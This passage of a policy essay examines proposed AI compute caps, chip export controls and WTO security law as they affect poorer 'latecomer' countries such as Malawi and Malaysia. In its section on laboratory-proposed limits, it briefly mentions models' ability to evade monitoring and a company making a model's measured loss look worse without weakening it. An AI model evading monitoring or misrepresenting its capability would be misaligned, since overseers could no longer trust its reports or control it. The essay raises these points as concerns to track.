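An earlier draft would remove the advantage of keeping old models. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) also sets the ceiling at 10²⁴ FLOP, but its Article II prohibits possessing and using systems above the ceiling as well as developing them, with no exception for existing systems. The leading companies would therefore have to withdraw their best products when the treaty took effect, so this proposal restricts the leaders most of those compared here.

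It would also take those products away from users in poor countries. A clinic in Lagos that relied on a large foreign model would lose it on the same day as a bank in New York. In return, the draft contains only a promise to work in good faith on distributing the benefits of safe AI. Enforcement would also be uneven. Barnett calls the verified deletion of a model's weights an unsolved problem, and the weights of the largest open models, at about a terabyte, fit on a portable drive. A leading country could secretly keep a copy, which a country that never had a large model could not do.

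Miotti would close the catch-up route by having all member states meet at least once a year to reconsider the ceiling, which he expects to fall as algorithms improve. An international agency could eventually lift the ceiling if it had compelling evidence that people could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. Regulation would begin at 10²¹ FLOP, which a single H100 could complete in about a month at the 16-bit speed used above (the draft itself counts 32-bit operations). Anyone above that threshold would have to show that they followed suitable safeguards, perhaps including outside audits. A large company can absorb the cost of compliance much more easily than a small laboratory in a country with no auditors.

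### Admission on conditions

The Secure Chips Agreement is close to a pure club. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that participating states export large quantities of the newest chips only to countries that meet the safeguards of a new International AI Agency. A country that fails can qualify later, which gives it a clearer way off the list than Brazil or Malaysia has under the November 2026 rule.

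Qualifying could be expensive, because a country would need a certified system for regulating frontier AI before it could buy chips on a large scale, even if it had no frontier developers to regulate. A country that stayed out would soon be at a disadvantage too. Belfield argues that new chips improve so quickly that a stockpile goes out of date within a few years.

Belfield concedes that critics may see an "unfair divide" in the plan, as they do in the nuclear treaty that inspired it, but answers that existing chip controls already shut countries out with no comparable path back in. That works as a reply to China, but it is less convincing for a country such as Peru, which can already buy chips and would have to meet a new condition to keep doing so.

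The leaders would have to accept inspection and safety testing, and regulators might in time refuse to approve a particular training run, but the agreement sets no upper limit on training compute. The threshold for extra scrutiny starts at 10²⁶ FLOP and is meant to rise with the frontier so that it affects only a few developers. This spares latecomers from rules written for much larger firms, but it also lets the leaders keep training larger models. The same paper explores a joint project by the United States and its allies to train frontier models, and says that a run of 10²⁹ FLOP may be possible by 2030. The countries that decide who may buy chips could therefore also be building the most powerful models.

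### Limits proposed by the leading laboratories

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed limits on AI that would apply to companies like itself. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested tying industry limits to a measure of model intelligence, according to Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and for developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each limit.

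The proposed measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely next words, so a lower perplexity means better prediction. Perplexity is *e* raised to the pretraining loss, the average error engineers track during this stage.

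For latecomers, a limit set in perplexity has an advantage over one set in FLOP. If a better algorithm makes a small training run as good as a large one, the improvement shows up in the model's perplexity but not in its FLOP count. A commentator from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, makes a similar point in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). Negotiators would not need to ban research to keep such a limit meaningful. A latecomer could use every new method until it reached the leaders' level, and might close part of the gap while the leaders waited for better safeguards.

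The leaders might keep advancing under the limit, however. Kaplan (2026), replying for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea of common limits but pointed out that pretraining loss does not capture what a model gains in the second stage, reinforcement learning, where it practises tasks and receives feedback. According to his figures, given in a Chinese report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal scale of general capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

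Kaplan also warned that a company could make its loss look worse without weakening the model. A limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may carry a greater risk of models acting against human intentions. He also wants to track finished models' overall capability, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. Tracking these would make it harder for the leaders to pull further ahead while formally obeying the limit.

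Even with better measures, the limits would be voluntary commitments by companies, which would also judge when to move past each one. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary on the OpenAI text, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That is harsh, but a latecomer could not rely on such a commitment. The proposal would at least have the right parties stop first.

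### The cost of waiting

Barnett argues that delay will make any serious limit harder to impose. Most AI chips are in American data centres, but legal trade and smuggling are quickly increasing the number in smaller countries. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. Once somebody has trained a catastrophically dangerous model, governments would have to monitor even small groups of chips to control its use.

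A late treaty might be worse for latecomers too. Scher and colleagues would let everyone keep using existing models, partly because it was not obvious in August 2025 that those models could do much to advance superintelligence. Models have improved greatly since then. If that judgement no longer holds, a treaty may have to restrict the use of finished models, and using models matters to many more countries than the right to train them.

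Barnett recommends starting now with measures that would keep a later limit possible. Governments would track chips, limit direct sales to small buyers, promote cloud access instead, and withhold chip-making equipment from countries unlikely to accept verification. He expects the costs to be relatively small, but the sales limits would fall on small buyers before any leading laboratory had stopped training. The limits would also make those buyers dependent on foreign data centres and weaken their bargaining position, because treaty negotiators must satisfy a government that has many chips on its territory. A latecomer that takes the danger seriously therefore has good reason to want an early treaty, but equally good reason to refuse the sales limits until the leaders accept a ceiling.

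## Checking whether the restriction holds back development

A poor country can face a restriction on AI and lose nothing by it. Checking whether the restriction holds back a country such as Malawi means comparing Malawi with the restriction to Malawi without it. Nobody can observe both, so researchers have to estimate one of them. Complaints often compare Malawi with the United States instead, but most of the gap between those countries existed before any restriction.

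For a cap on chips, the estimate starts with simple arithmetic:

chips lost = chips the country would have bought − the cap (or zero, if the cap is higher)

The Diffusion Rule's allocation of 50,000 H100s would not have limited a country whose buyers could pay for and power only 3,000, but it would have left a country whose buyers wanted 200,000 short by 150,000.

This leaves out some slower effects. A cap that does not restrict a country today may do so in ten years if the country grows. Investors may avoid a country that the US government has put on a list. A limit on foreign laboratories may change which models people can download, even in a country that buys no chips.

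### Where the compute is

The best current figures are in *Geopolitics of AI* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development. Epoch combined customs records with data on domestic chip production. In October 2026 it estimated that 72% of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Latecomers share the remaining 18% or so with Europe, Japan and the Gulf states.

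Customs records are informative because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, according to 何 (2026) in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. 何 puts the American share for the first half of 2026 at 78%. Smuggling makes the figures less certain. Epoch separately estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025.

ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, counts only 32 countries with data centres suited to advanced AI development. More than 150 countries have none. Africa and South America have almost none, while India has at least five. Ordinary data centres, which may hold no AI chips, are more common but still scarce in Africa. *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026) cites industry listings of about 256 on the continent, including 64 in South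 Africa and 28 in Nigeria, against 540 in the United Kingdom.

A data centre's location is also weak evidence of who controls it. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, points out that the US government can claim jurisdiction over some of them because their operators are American. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that customers can rent many of these systems from abroad, so a system's location doesn't establish who uses its chips.

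AI use is much less lopsided. Microsoft estimated that 24.7% of working-age people in the Global North were using AI tools in late 2025, against 14.1% in the Global South, though the gap was widening. GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026) reports that people use AI in nearly 150 countries, so people in many countries evidently use it without a domestic AI data centre.

### What holds adoption back

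Many people cannot use AI for reasons unrelated to chip licences. Digital Watch's *Global AI adoption rises quickly but benefits remain unequal* reports that nearly half the world lacks the basics needed for AI tools. In sub-Saharan Africa, only a quarter of people have reliable internet access, and CSIS's *An Open Door* also finds a 29% gap between men and women in mobile phone use. Low digital literacy and language barriers also limit AI use. Countries where people mainly speak languages with little text online use AI less than comparable countries do.

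Building data centres takes a great deal of electricity. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) gives the peak draw of a server with eight H100s as 10.2 kilowatts. The Diffusion Rule's 50,000 chips would fill 6,250 such servers:

6,250 × 10.2 kW ≈ 64 megawatts

Cooling and other overheads would raise this to between 77 and 115 megawatts, depending on the building and the climate. Kyrgyzstan's entire data-centre capacity is 5 megawatts. Water can also be a problem. At the rates given for evaporative cooling in hot climates, even 1,024 GPUs (the type of chip that does most AI work) running at full power would use roughly 21 to 34 million litres a year.

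Cheap electricity alone is not enough to attract data centres. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, a World Bank working paper (Lokshin 2026), models trade in computing services among 85 countries. Kyrgyzstan has the lowest potential production cost but attracts virtually no foreign investment in data centres. Among developing economies, Malaysia, India and Brazil attract the most, although they rank in the middle on cost. This is because hardware makes up about 90% of the cost and has a world price, so production costs differ between countries by only 12–20%. If a local operator pays ten percentage points more for capital than a large Western company, each GPU-hour costs $0.29 more, about four times the spread in electricity costs among the twenty cheapest producers.

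Lokshin also finds that foreign buyers' distrust of a country's laws or politics can eliminate nearly all its potential exports. A government that wants computing power only for its own hospitals is less exposed to this, but it still has to pay for the capital. A restriction may add to the distrust, since a country that Washington calls a "higher-than-normal risk" will probably find it harder to reassure lenders. The restriction could therefore do more harm than the loss of the chips alone.

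The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (2026) argues that indebted governments have little room for expensive AI industrial policies, and that officials often measure the full cost of such policies poorly. According to CSIS, President Javier Milei has promoted Argentina as a regional AI power, while economic instability has led to deep cuts in education and science.

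For many latecomers, then, chip controls are not the main obstacle, but they can still do harm. A government that expects never to get the chips has less reason to build power lines, and one that does build them may find that the controls have become its main obstacle.

### Using AI or building it

Most of the gains from AI may come from using it. A farmer benefits from a good crop forecast wherever the model was trained. Drawing on interviews, surveys and case studies in the Global South, Kapur and Rosenberg argue in *Closing the Adoption Gap* that the gap between what AI can do and what it is doing matters more than frontier capabilities. The Atlantic Council likewise thinks the next billion users need practical infrastructure more than further breakthroughs. On this view, a limit on frontier training would do latecomers little harm, because they were not going to train frontier models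 anyway.

Waiting also saves money. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) cites research showing that the compute needed for a given capability halves about every eight months. GPT-4's training run cost around $40 million, according to The Cairo Review's *Silicon Borders*. At that rate, an equivalent run four years later, after six halvings, would need one sixty-fourth of the compute and cost about $600,000 at unchanged prices. This saving depends on access to the newer methods, which a research ban could block.

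Egan wants the United States to supply its partners with computing power below the frontier. She also wants it to support useful applications abroad, partly to reduce demand for "sovereign frontier compute". Her stated aim is American leadership. A latecomer might still gain from the offer, but the advice to use AI rather than build it also suits the countries that build it.

Supporters of domestic capability argue, among other things, that engineers who train models acquire skills that customers do not. This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence of how much this learning adds to a poor country's income. Irwin found with American tinplate that an industry can develop sooner and still cost more than it returns. Engineers can also learn without working at the frontier, since much of the research that Barnett examined needs only a few chips.

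A second reason is local language. Companies have little commercial incentive to improve a model for a language with few paying speakers, so somebody at home may have to do it. Fortunately, adapting an existing model is cheap. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on another billion tokens of, say, Chichewa takes about

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁹ = 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP

Eight H100s at 40% of peak speed could do that in about a day and a half. Collecting a billion good tokens may well be harder than getting the chips.

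Domestic capability can also bring bargaining power, though this depends on what the country controls. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements. It links Swiss companies to nine positions in the chain, but only one activity takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam hosts four activities, including the assembly and testing of chips, while its own companies are linked to one. Neither having linked companies nor hosting activities gives a government control by itself. National AI strategies tend to name finished products and overlook materials, packaging and networking hardware, so a latecomer might get more leverage from one of these overlooked areas than from a second-rate language model.

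In light of the June 2026 directive, the strongest reason is vulnerability to decisions by a supplier's government. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, argue that access to frontier AI is becoming part of national cyber defence and that the supplying governments can revoke it. The problem is older than AI. According to the Cairo Review, the Reagan administration debated for years whether to let India buy an American supercomputer before licensing a mid-powered one.

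Woodward and Rogoyski think all but a handful of states can achieve only partial independence. They recommend running models at home, holding open-weight models in reserve, sharing capacity within a region and negotiating guarantees of access. A latecomer needs chips for most of this but does not need to train a frontier model. A limit on frontier training therefore does little to weaken the case for domestic capability, whereas a limit on buying chips can weaken it a lot.

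### How far open models and rented compute help

Once a country has downloaded an open-weight model, the supplier cannot withdraw it. A health ministry can adapt the model and keep patients' records on its own machines. *Openness in AI development* (Giandana Gigena, 2026) presents openness as a path to long-term independence. Open models used to be about 15 months behind closed ones in the studies CSIS cites. The gap has since narrowed to some months, and the best open models now come from China.

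However, someone still has to supply the hardware to run the model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) uses a classification of countries by the chips available in their public cloud data centres: a "Compute North" with chips for training, a "Compute South" with chips only for running models, and a "Compute Desert" with neither. An organisation in a Compute Desert country can run a small model on ordinary servers or send its data to a provider abroad. The paper argues that restricting open weights would push more countries towards foreign providers.

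Renting computing power abroad avoids the cost of a data centre and much of the power problem. It also brings slower responses, charges for moving data and disputes over whose law applies. The supplier's government can interfere too, and there are few suppliers. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. China is a limited alternative for now, because Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Renting therefore helps a poor country much more than it helps one that objects to depending on foreign suppliers.

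Open models also depend on someone else's frontier training, because a developer has to train a large model before it can publish the weights. The ceiling in the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues would stop all developers from training such models. Latecomers could keep adapting the models they already had, since the Chichewa example is far below the draft's limit on further training, but they would get no new large models.

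A training limit would therefore deprive latecomers of the free improvements they now get from other people's training, even though they train no large models themselves. Closed models would also stop improving, so latecomers would fall no further behind, but their people would still lose future benefits. A rule that banned publishing weights but let companies keep training closed models would be worse for latecomers, because they would lose the open models and fall further behind.

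### Malawi and Malaysia

Malawi is a low-income country where most homes have no electricity connection. Buying all the chips the Diffusion Rule allowed it would have cost roughly a tenth of its annual economic output. Even without the rule, Malawi would not have bought nearly that many, so the rule would have caused it no immediate loss. The five-country licence of November 2026 does not apply to Malawi either.

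The complaint about being kept poor applies to Malawi only when a restriction covers the models that Malawians use. Under Miotti's ban on using large models, patients whose clinics relied on one could be worse off within days. Ending the release of new open models would do damage more slowly. Malawi would depend on foreign suppliers even without a restriction, but a restriction can make that dependence harder to escape. The complaint about being kept behind is weak this year, but it would be strong under a permanent freeze on chip holdings, because the freeze would still apply after Malawi had built its power stations.

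Malaysia, a middle-income country, has a very different problem. ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, an interview from January 2025, says Malaysia was adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity within a few years, as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. CSIS thought it was on course to become the world's third-largest data-centre country by 2026. The 50,000 H100s allowed under the Diffusion Rule's cap would have used only about 3–4% of the three gigawatts. Not all of that capacity was for AI, but the cap would clearly have restricted local buyers.

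Malaysia's total chip supply might still have fallen only modestly. The chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis suggested that the Diffusion Rule might shift chips to large American companies operating overseas without much reducing the total shipped. The exemption for American-owned buyers in the November 2026 rule could have a similar effect. Malaysia might keep many of the buildings and much of the construction work while its own operators lost business to Amazon or Microsoft.

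Some of the lost trade may also be trade that the controls were meant to stop. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, considers this gap consistent with large-scale smuggling. Malaysia's loss looks smaller if we assume that customs officers would have caught the smugglers anyway.

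Malaysia's strongest complaint is that the rule would keep it dependent, since foreign companies would own more of the capacity on its soil and Washington would decide who else could expand. Malaysian operators also have a good case that the rule keeps them behind their American competitors. The claim that it makes Malaysians poor is weaker, although Anwar fears for tens of thousands of workers, and it would be worth properly estimating how many jobs would be lost if American firms took over the planned projects. Those operators and a clinic in Malawi would need different remedies, because cheap subscriptions to an American model wouldn't help the operators and a larger chip allocation wouldn't help the clinic.

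## Telling a security reason from a protectionist one

The licence that Malaysian data-centre operators now need protects their American competitors, whether or not the officials who wrote it intended that. A security measure can have this effect by accident, but a government can also cite security when it only wants to protect its industry. States have argued about how to tell the two apart since they wrote the rules of world trade.

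### What trade law lets a state do

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) of 1947, which the World Trade Organization (WTO) now administers, generally forbids bans and quotas on exports and requires members to treat one another equally. A control on chip exports would normally break both rules. Article XXI, the security exception, lets a state take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" if the action concerns nuclear materials, concerns arms or other goods that supply a military, or is taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

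The dispute is over the words "which it considers". If they cover the whole clause, a state can excuse almost anything by saying it feels threatened. *Security Exceptions* (2025), a Jean Monnet Program course text, notes that no panel had to interpret the article until 2019. In that case, Ukraine complained that Russia was stopping Ukrainian goods from crossing Russian territory to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia replied that it was acting in an emergency and that the WTO had no power to examine the matter further.

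The WTO (2019) panel rejected that reply, partly on the strength of the minutes from 1947. A Dutch delegate had worried that the exception might be "a very big loophole". The American delegate answered that it must not be so broad that countries could adopt commercial measures "under the guise of security". The panel concluded that a state relying on an emergency must meet three conditions:

- The emergency must exist as a matter of fact. The panel defined it as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state.
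- The state must be protecting essential interests, such as its territory, its population or public order. It may define these for itself, but only in good faith, and it may not relabel trade interests as security interests.
- The measure must have a believable connection to those interests. *The Russia – Traffic in Transit Panel Report* (2019), a post on a trade-law blog, quotes the standard as "a minimum requirement of plausibility".

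Russia met all three conditions and won. It had only hinted at what the emergency was, but the panel found this "minimally satisfactory" because the situation was so close to war, according to the Canadian Bar Association's *WTO panel*.

Article XXI of the GATT is a weak test of fairness. The WTO panel that heard Ukraine's complaint against Russia considered it irrelevant who had caused the emergency, so Russia could rely on a conflict that followed its own annexation of Crimea. The panel also did not ask whether a less harmful measure would have worked. A state can therefore satisfy Article XXI with a restriction that hurts its neighbours far more than its safety requires.

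The article does have some force. In 2018 the United States put tariffs on steel and aluminium, arguing that dependence on imports threatened its national security. In December 2022 four WTO panels, in cases brought by China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey, found that the tariffs did not qualify for the exception (Inside Trade, *WTO panels reject U.S. national security claims for Section 232 tariffs*). The Office of the US Trade Representative replied that "issues of national security cannot be reviewed in WTO dispute settlement" and that the United States had held this position for over 70 years (USTR, 2022). Jon Johnson, in *WTO Panel Finds Against US Section 232 Tariffs, USTR Slams Findings*, calls this at best a self-serving reinterpretation of history, since the United States helped to draft the text. The minutes support the American position slightly more than Johnson suggests, because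 the same American delegate also said that a state at war must determine its security interests for itself.

The United States then appealed. This put the rulings on hold indefinitely, because the WTO's Appellate Body has had too few members to hear appeals since 2019 and the United States blocks new appointments, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *United States Notifies Intent to Appeal WTO Panel Reports*. In November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time to start filling the vacancies, and the United States again refused (WTO, *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States*, 2026). A latecomer could therefore win a case against the United States and gain only a published opinion.

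### China's case against the chip controls

China brought the most direct legal challenge to the American chip controls, the dispute known as DS615, on 12 December 2022, three days after the steel rulings. According to USTR's *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*, China alleges unequal treatment, forbidden export restrictions, failures in how the United States publishes and administers its rules, and breaches of the agreements on investment, patents and services. Kanth (2022) reports in *Trade* that China also accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security too far. When Taiwan asked to join the talks, USTR replied by restating its position that the WTO cannot review security issues.

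USTR lists the case as pending and shows documents only from consultations, the first stage of the dispute. China appears not to have asked for a panel by early December 2026, perhaps because the United States could appeal any defeat to the WTO's Appellate Body, which is not functioning.

A ruling would still be useful, because the panel would need to decide whether the rivalry between the United States and China amounts to an emergency, or whether AI chips count as goods that supply a military. The American argument about military supply is much stronger for chips than it was for Norwegian steel. If Malaysia complained, the panel would also need to decide whether that rivalry can excuse a restriction on a third country.

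### Six questions to ask

Since the law asks for so little, a judge of fairness needs something stricter. These questions can be answered from a rule's text and its history, without guessing at what officials privately wanted:

1. **Is the danger specified?** The government should say who might do what with the chips or the model. It may have good reason to keep its evidence secret, but it can usually name the danger, and it can show the evidence in confidence to the government it is restricting.
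2. **Does the limit track the danger or the competitor?** Look for harmless buyers that it stops and for equally risky ones that it lets through.
3. **Does it bind the restricting state's own firms?** If the fear is that a model could escape human control, it matters little whether the model was trained in Texas or Kenya. If the fear is a hostile army, the question carries less weight, because no state disarms itself in order to deny weapons to an enemy.
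4. **Would a milder measure do?** Inspection or a limit on particular customers may remove most of the danger at a fraction of the cost.
5. **Can a country earn release?** A security reason depends on facts, such as weak customs checks. A government that cannot say which facts would have to change probably has not thought hard about the reason, or has another one.
6. **Can somebody buy a way out?** Money rarely makes a dangerous thing safer.

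Trade law already applies something like the third question to conservation. A state that limits exports to save a scarce resource must limit its own use too. The United States, the European Union and Japan relied on this rule in the case they won against China's rare-earth quotas in 2014.

One bad answer is not enough reason to reject a measure, because a government in a hurry may fail to explain a good rule. Even a well-explained rule may be far too broad.

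### Paying for permission

Nvidia's H20 chip provides an unusually clear test of the sixth question. Nvidia designed the chip to stay within earlier American limits on sales to China. The Trump administration blocked its sale there in 2025, then relented after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied the president in person, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025). In August of that year, Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from such sales in return for licences.

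In December 2025 President Trump announced that China could also buy the H200, a much stronger chip, for a 25% share. The next month BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved chips of this class from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes the payment as a 25% tariff.

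The H20 has a TPP of about 2,370. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same TPP, so the increase is

15,800 ÷ 2,370 ≈ 6.7

The government raised its share by ten percentage points and permitted a chip nearly seven times as powerful. Nvidia's paying the charge would not reduce any serious harm a Chinese military laboratory could do with an H200.

Huang defended the sales on strategic grounds, arguing that America was better off with China depending on American chips than doing without them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick put it more crudely, saying he wanted Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". According to Phenomenal World, that offended Beijing, and Chinese officials told developers not to buy the H20. But even if dependence is a sound strategy, it doesn't require a fee. The conditions in the January rule, such as independent testing of the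 chips and security checks on the buyers, are much more plausibly about safety.

This evidence doesn't show that the controls were a pretext all along, as some critics conclude, because the people who sold the exemption were largely not the people who had designed the controls. In a letter to Lutnick, security experts and former officials of the first Trump administration called the H20 decision "a strategic misstep". The January rule also kept Nvidia's newest chips out of China's reach. But the sales do undermine any claim that an H200 in Chinese hands is intolerable.

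Limits that are for sale also set a bad precedent for latecomers. China could strike such a bargain because Nvidia badly wanted its market. Malawi has no such market to offer, so these limits will mainly bind countries that companies aren't eager to sell to.

### Diversion and the five-country rule

The danger the government cites for the November 2026 rule is that Chinese firms get American computing power through third countries, by smuggling chips or renting them. The public evidence is strongest for Malaysia and Singapore. Juniewicz's comparison of customs records found a $3 billion gap between Malaysian exports and Chinese imports. According to Phenomenal World, a committee of the US House of Representatives also concluded that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, had bought Nvidia chips through intermediaries in Singapore. Chatham House is more cautious and writes only that traders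 have "allegedly" used the two countries as grey markets.

Chip smuggling into China is large enough to matter. Epoch AI's lowest estimate for smuggled chips there is equivalent to 290,000 H100s. If these all ran together at 40% of peak speed, they would complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about ten days, though in practice they must be scattered among many owners.

For the other three countries, the public case is weak. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026), BIS did not quantify the remote access it wants to stop. Morrison Foerster says the rule cites diversion risks for all five countries, including Brazil. That is a very general reason. Washington may have intelligence that it cannot publish, but Brazil can't easily rebut a charge or fix a weakness without knowing the specifics.

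Critics reply that the controls don't work anyway. Chatham House argues that smuggling weakens them and that better algorithms make them less important, and points to DeepSeek's strong, cheap models. Phenomenal World argues that either DeepSeek managed without the forbidden chips or the controls failed to keep them out. But controls that slow a rival without stopping it can still have some value. Smuggled chips cost more and arrive later, and Chatham House itself accepts evidence that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power.

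A better objection concerns the H200. If an approved Chinese company can buy the chip directly, then smuggling it through Malaysia mainly evades the charge and the vetting. The diversion argument is much more convincing for the newer chips that China cannot buy, yet the five-country licence covers the H200 too.

The exemption for buyers with an American parent looks the most like protectionism. It can be defended on the grounds that the parent answers to American courts, the exporter must report each sale, and the separate limit on serving Chinese customers still applies. But a Singaporean operator that accepted the same reporting and let inspectors count its chips would pose little more risk than Amazon's subsidiary in Singapore, and the rule would still require it to apply for a licence.

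A milder measure is also available, at least for smuggling. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress when Chatham House wrote in April, would require companies to verify that AI chips stay in authorised locations. This check could not reveal who was renting a chip over the internet, but the customer control already covers renting.

The customer control therefore does fairly well on the test. It is a response to a specified danger and is aimed at large users from particular countries, although it covers a Sudanese start-up as well as Alibaba. The five-country licence has a real security reason in Malaysia and Singapore but an unproven one in the other countries, and its exemption is wider than security requires.

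The Diffusion Rule's country allocations were harder to justify on security grounds. The rule allotted Portugal and Pakistan the same number of chips regardless of their records on smuggling, and Chatham House reads it as an attempt to preserve America's "first-mover advantage". That is a reason to hold competitors back even if none of them is dangerous. The rule's security requirements for data centres were easier to justify, because stealing a model's weights gives the thief a full copy of the model.

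### The order that cut off foreign users

The June 2026 directive had a more specific legal basis than users could have known. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that the letter to Anthropic relied partly on the risk that the models would be diverted to military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The firm thinks this concern has a factual basis in the models' reported ability to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. But the government published neither the order nor its reasons, which Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) criticized at the time.

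The limit was poorly matched to the danger. Mayer Brown found no precedent for applying those grounds to every foreign person regardless of country. An American criminal could have used the same jailbreak, and the limit also covered people with no connection to Russian intelligence, such as a nurse in Nairobi. When Commerce made its first exception two weeks later, it readmitted trusted American partners together with their foreign employees, which suggests that nationality had been a poor guide to risk. And if Anthropic was right that other public models could find the same flaws, the order removed only one source of that capability.

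The government has partly explained why it did not use milder measures. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release and failed. Blocking users in China and Russia would have matched the stated reason more closely, though determined users can disguise their location.

The terms for lifting the controls were reasonable. According to Cyber Security News (2026), Anthropic agreed to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use and work with the government on releasing future models, while the Commerce Department reserved the right to bring the controls back. Those promises address the danger, which a share of revenue would not. But the two sides settled them in private, so another developer or a foreign government could not have read them in advance and prepared.

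The order was not protectionist, because it took an American company's best product off the market and gave foreign customers a reason to look elsewhere. Just Security reports a different suspicion, that the government was singling out Anthropic, which it had already designated a supply-chain risk. That may be true, but Mayer Brown notes that another developer also restricted a launch at the government's request that month. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes a wider pattern of "voluntary" reviews of new models, backed by the threat of export controls. The order had a plausible reason but was far too broad, and that harmed foreign users.

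### Mixed motives, and what a good reason leaves owing

A government can have more than one motive for a restriction. Phenomenal World describes two camps in Washington. Security officials want to deny China chips, while an industry camp led by Trump's AI adviser David Sacks sees controls as lost earnings. A rule that both camps accept will usually include something for each. The BIS announcement of the November rule combines the protection of sensitive technology with a commitment to "promoting the global adoption of American technology".

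The technology makes the two reasons even harder to tell apart, because armies and cloud businesses use the same chips. The letter against the H20 sales warned about America's "economic and military edge", and its signatories may not have felt any need to separate the economic from the military.

A more useful test is to ask what each part of a rule adds to safety. The customer control adds safety because without it Chinese firms could rent as much American computing power as they liked. Removing the exemption for American-owned buyers would not reduce safety and would only raise costs for Amazon and Microsoft. The exemption may still be sensible, since it spares officials from checking buyers they can already supervise, but then other buyers who accept supervision should have it too.

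Even when a rule passes every question, the people it restricts may still have a claim to compensation. When a government kills a farmer's healthy poultry to stop the spread of bird flu, it often pays for the birds, and the payment isn't an admission that the cull was wrong. The farmer has lost something for everyone else's benefit. A law-abiding data-centre company in Johor that cannot expand because its neighbours smuggled chips is in much the same position, though the smugglers themselves are owed nothing for the trade they lost.

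When negotiators were drafting the security exception in July 1947, an Australian delegate asked whether a country harmed by a security measure would have any recourse. The American delegate replied that it could not claim a violation, but should have the right to "seek redress of some kind", according to the minutes in the WTO panel's report. The United States now insists more firmly than any other state on judging its own security, but it accepted then that a country might be entitled to seek redress even for a justified measure.

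### Two ways to get it wrong

A latecomer that treats every control as protectionism will oppose some rules that protect its own people. A foreign intelligence service can launch a cyberattack on a hospital in Accra as easily as on one in Ohio, and the defences in Accra are probably weaker. The mistake usually comes from assuming that whoever gains from a rule must have written it for that reason. Phenomenal World's account of industry influence explains the H20 sales well, but it doesn't easily explain the original ban, which cost Nvidia a great deal of business, and it explains the June directive even less well.

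Accepting every appeal to security is at least as harmful. Norway would have had to accept that its steel endangered the United States, and Ukraine that its lorries endangered Russia. The restricting government would also have no reason to collect evidence or draft narrowly if invoking security were enough. The mistake can last a long time, because the five-country rule has no end date. Brazil, Thailand and Indonesia can use the current comment period to ask what evidence led to their listing and what would get them removed.

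## Choosing whose claims to compare: nations or individuals

The Diffusion Rule offered India and Estonia 50,000 H100s each. This treated the two states equally but gave Estonia about a thousand times as many chips per person. Equal shares per person would have looked just as odd, because at India's rate of one chip for every 29,000 people, Estonia would have received 47 chips, too few to fill six servers.

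The choice of unit also affects which losses count. Someone comparing individuals will ask whether a nurse in Malawi can use a good model, and won't care much who owns it. Someone comparing nations will ask whether Malawi can make its own decisions about AI, even if a foreign subscription would serve the nurse just as well. The complaint about being kept poor therefore gets the most weight when individuals are compared, while comparing nations gives more weight to the complaints about being kept behind or dependent.

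### The case for nations

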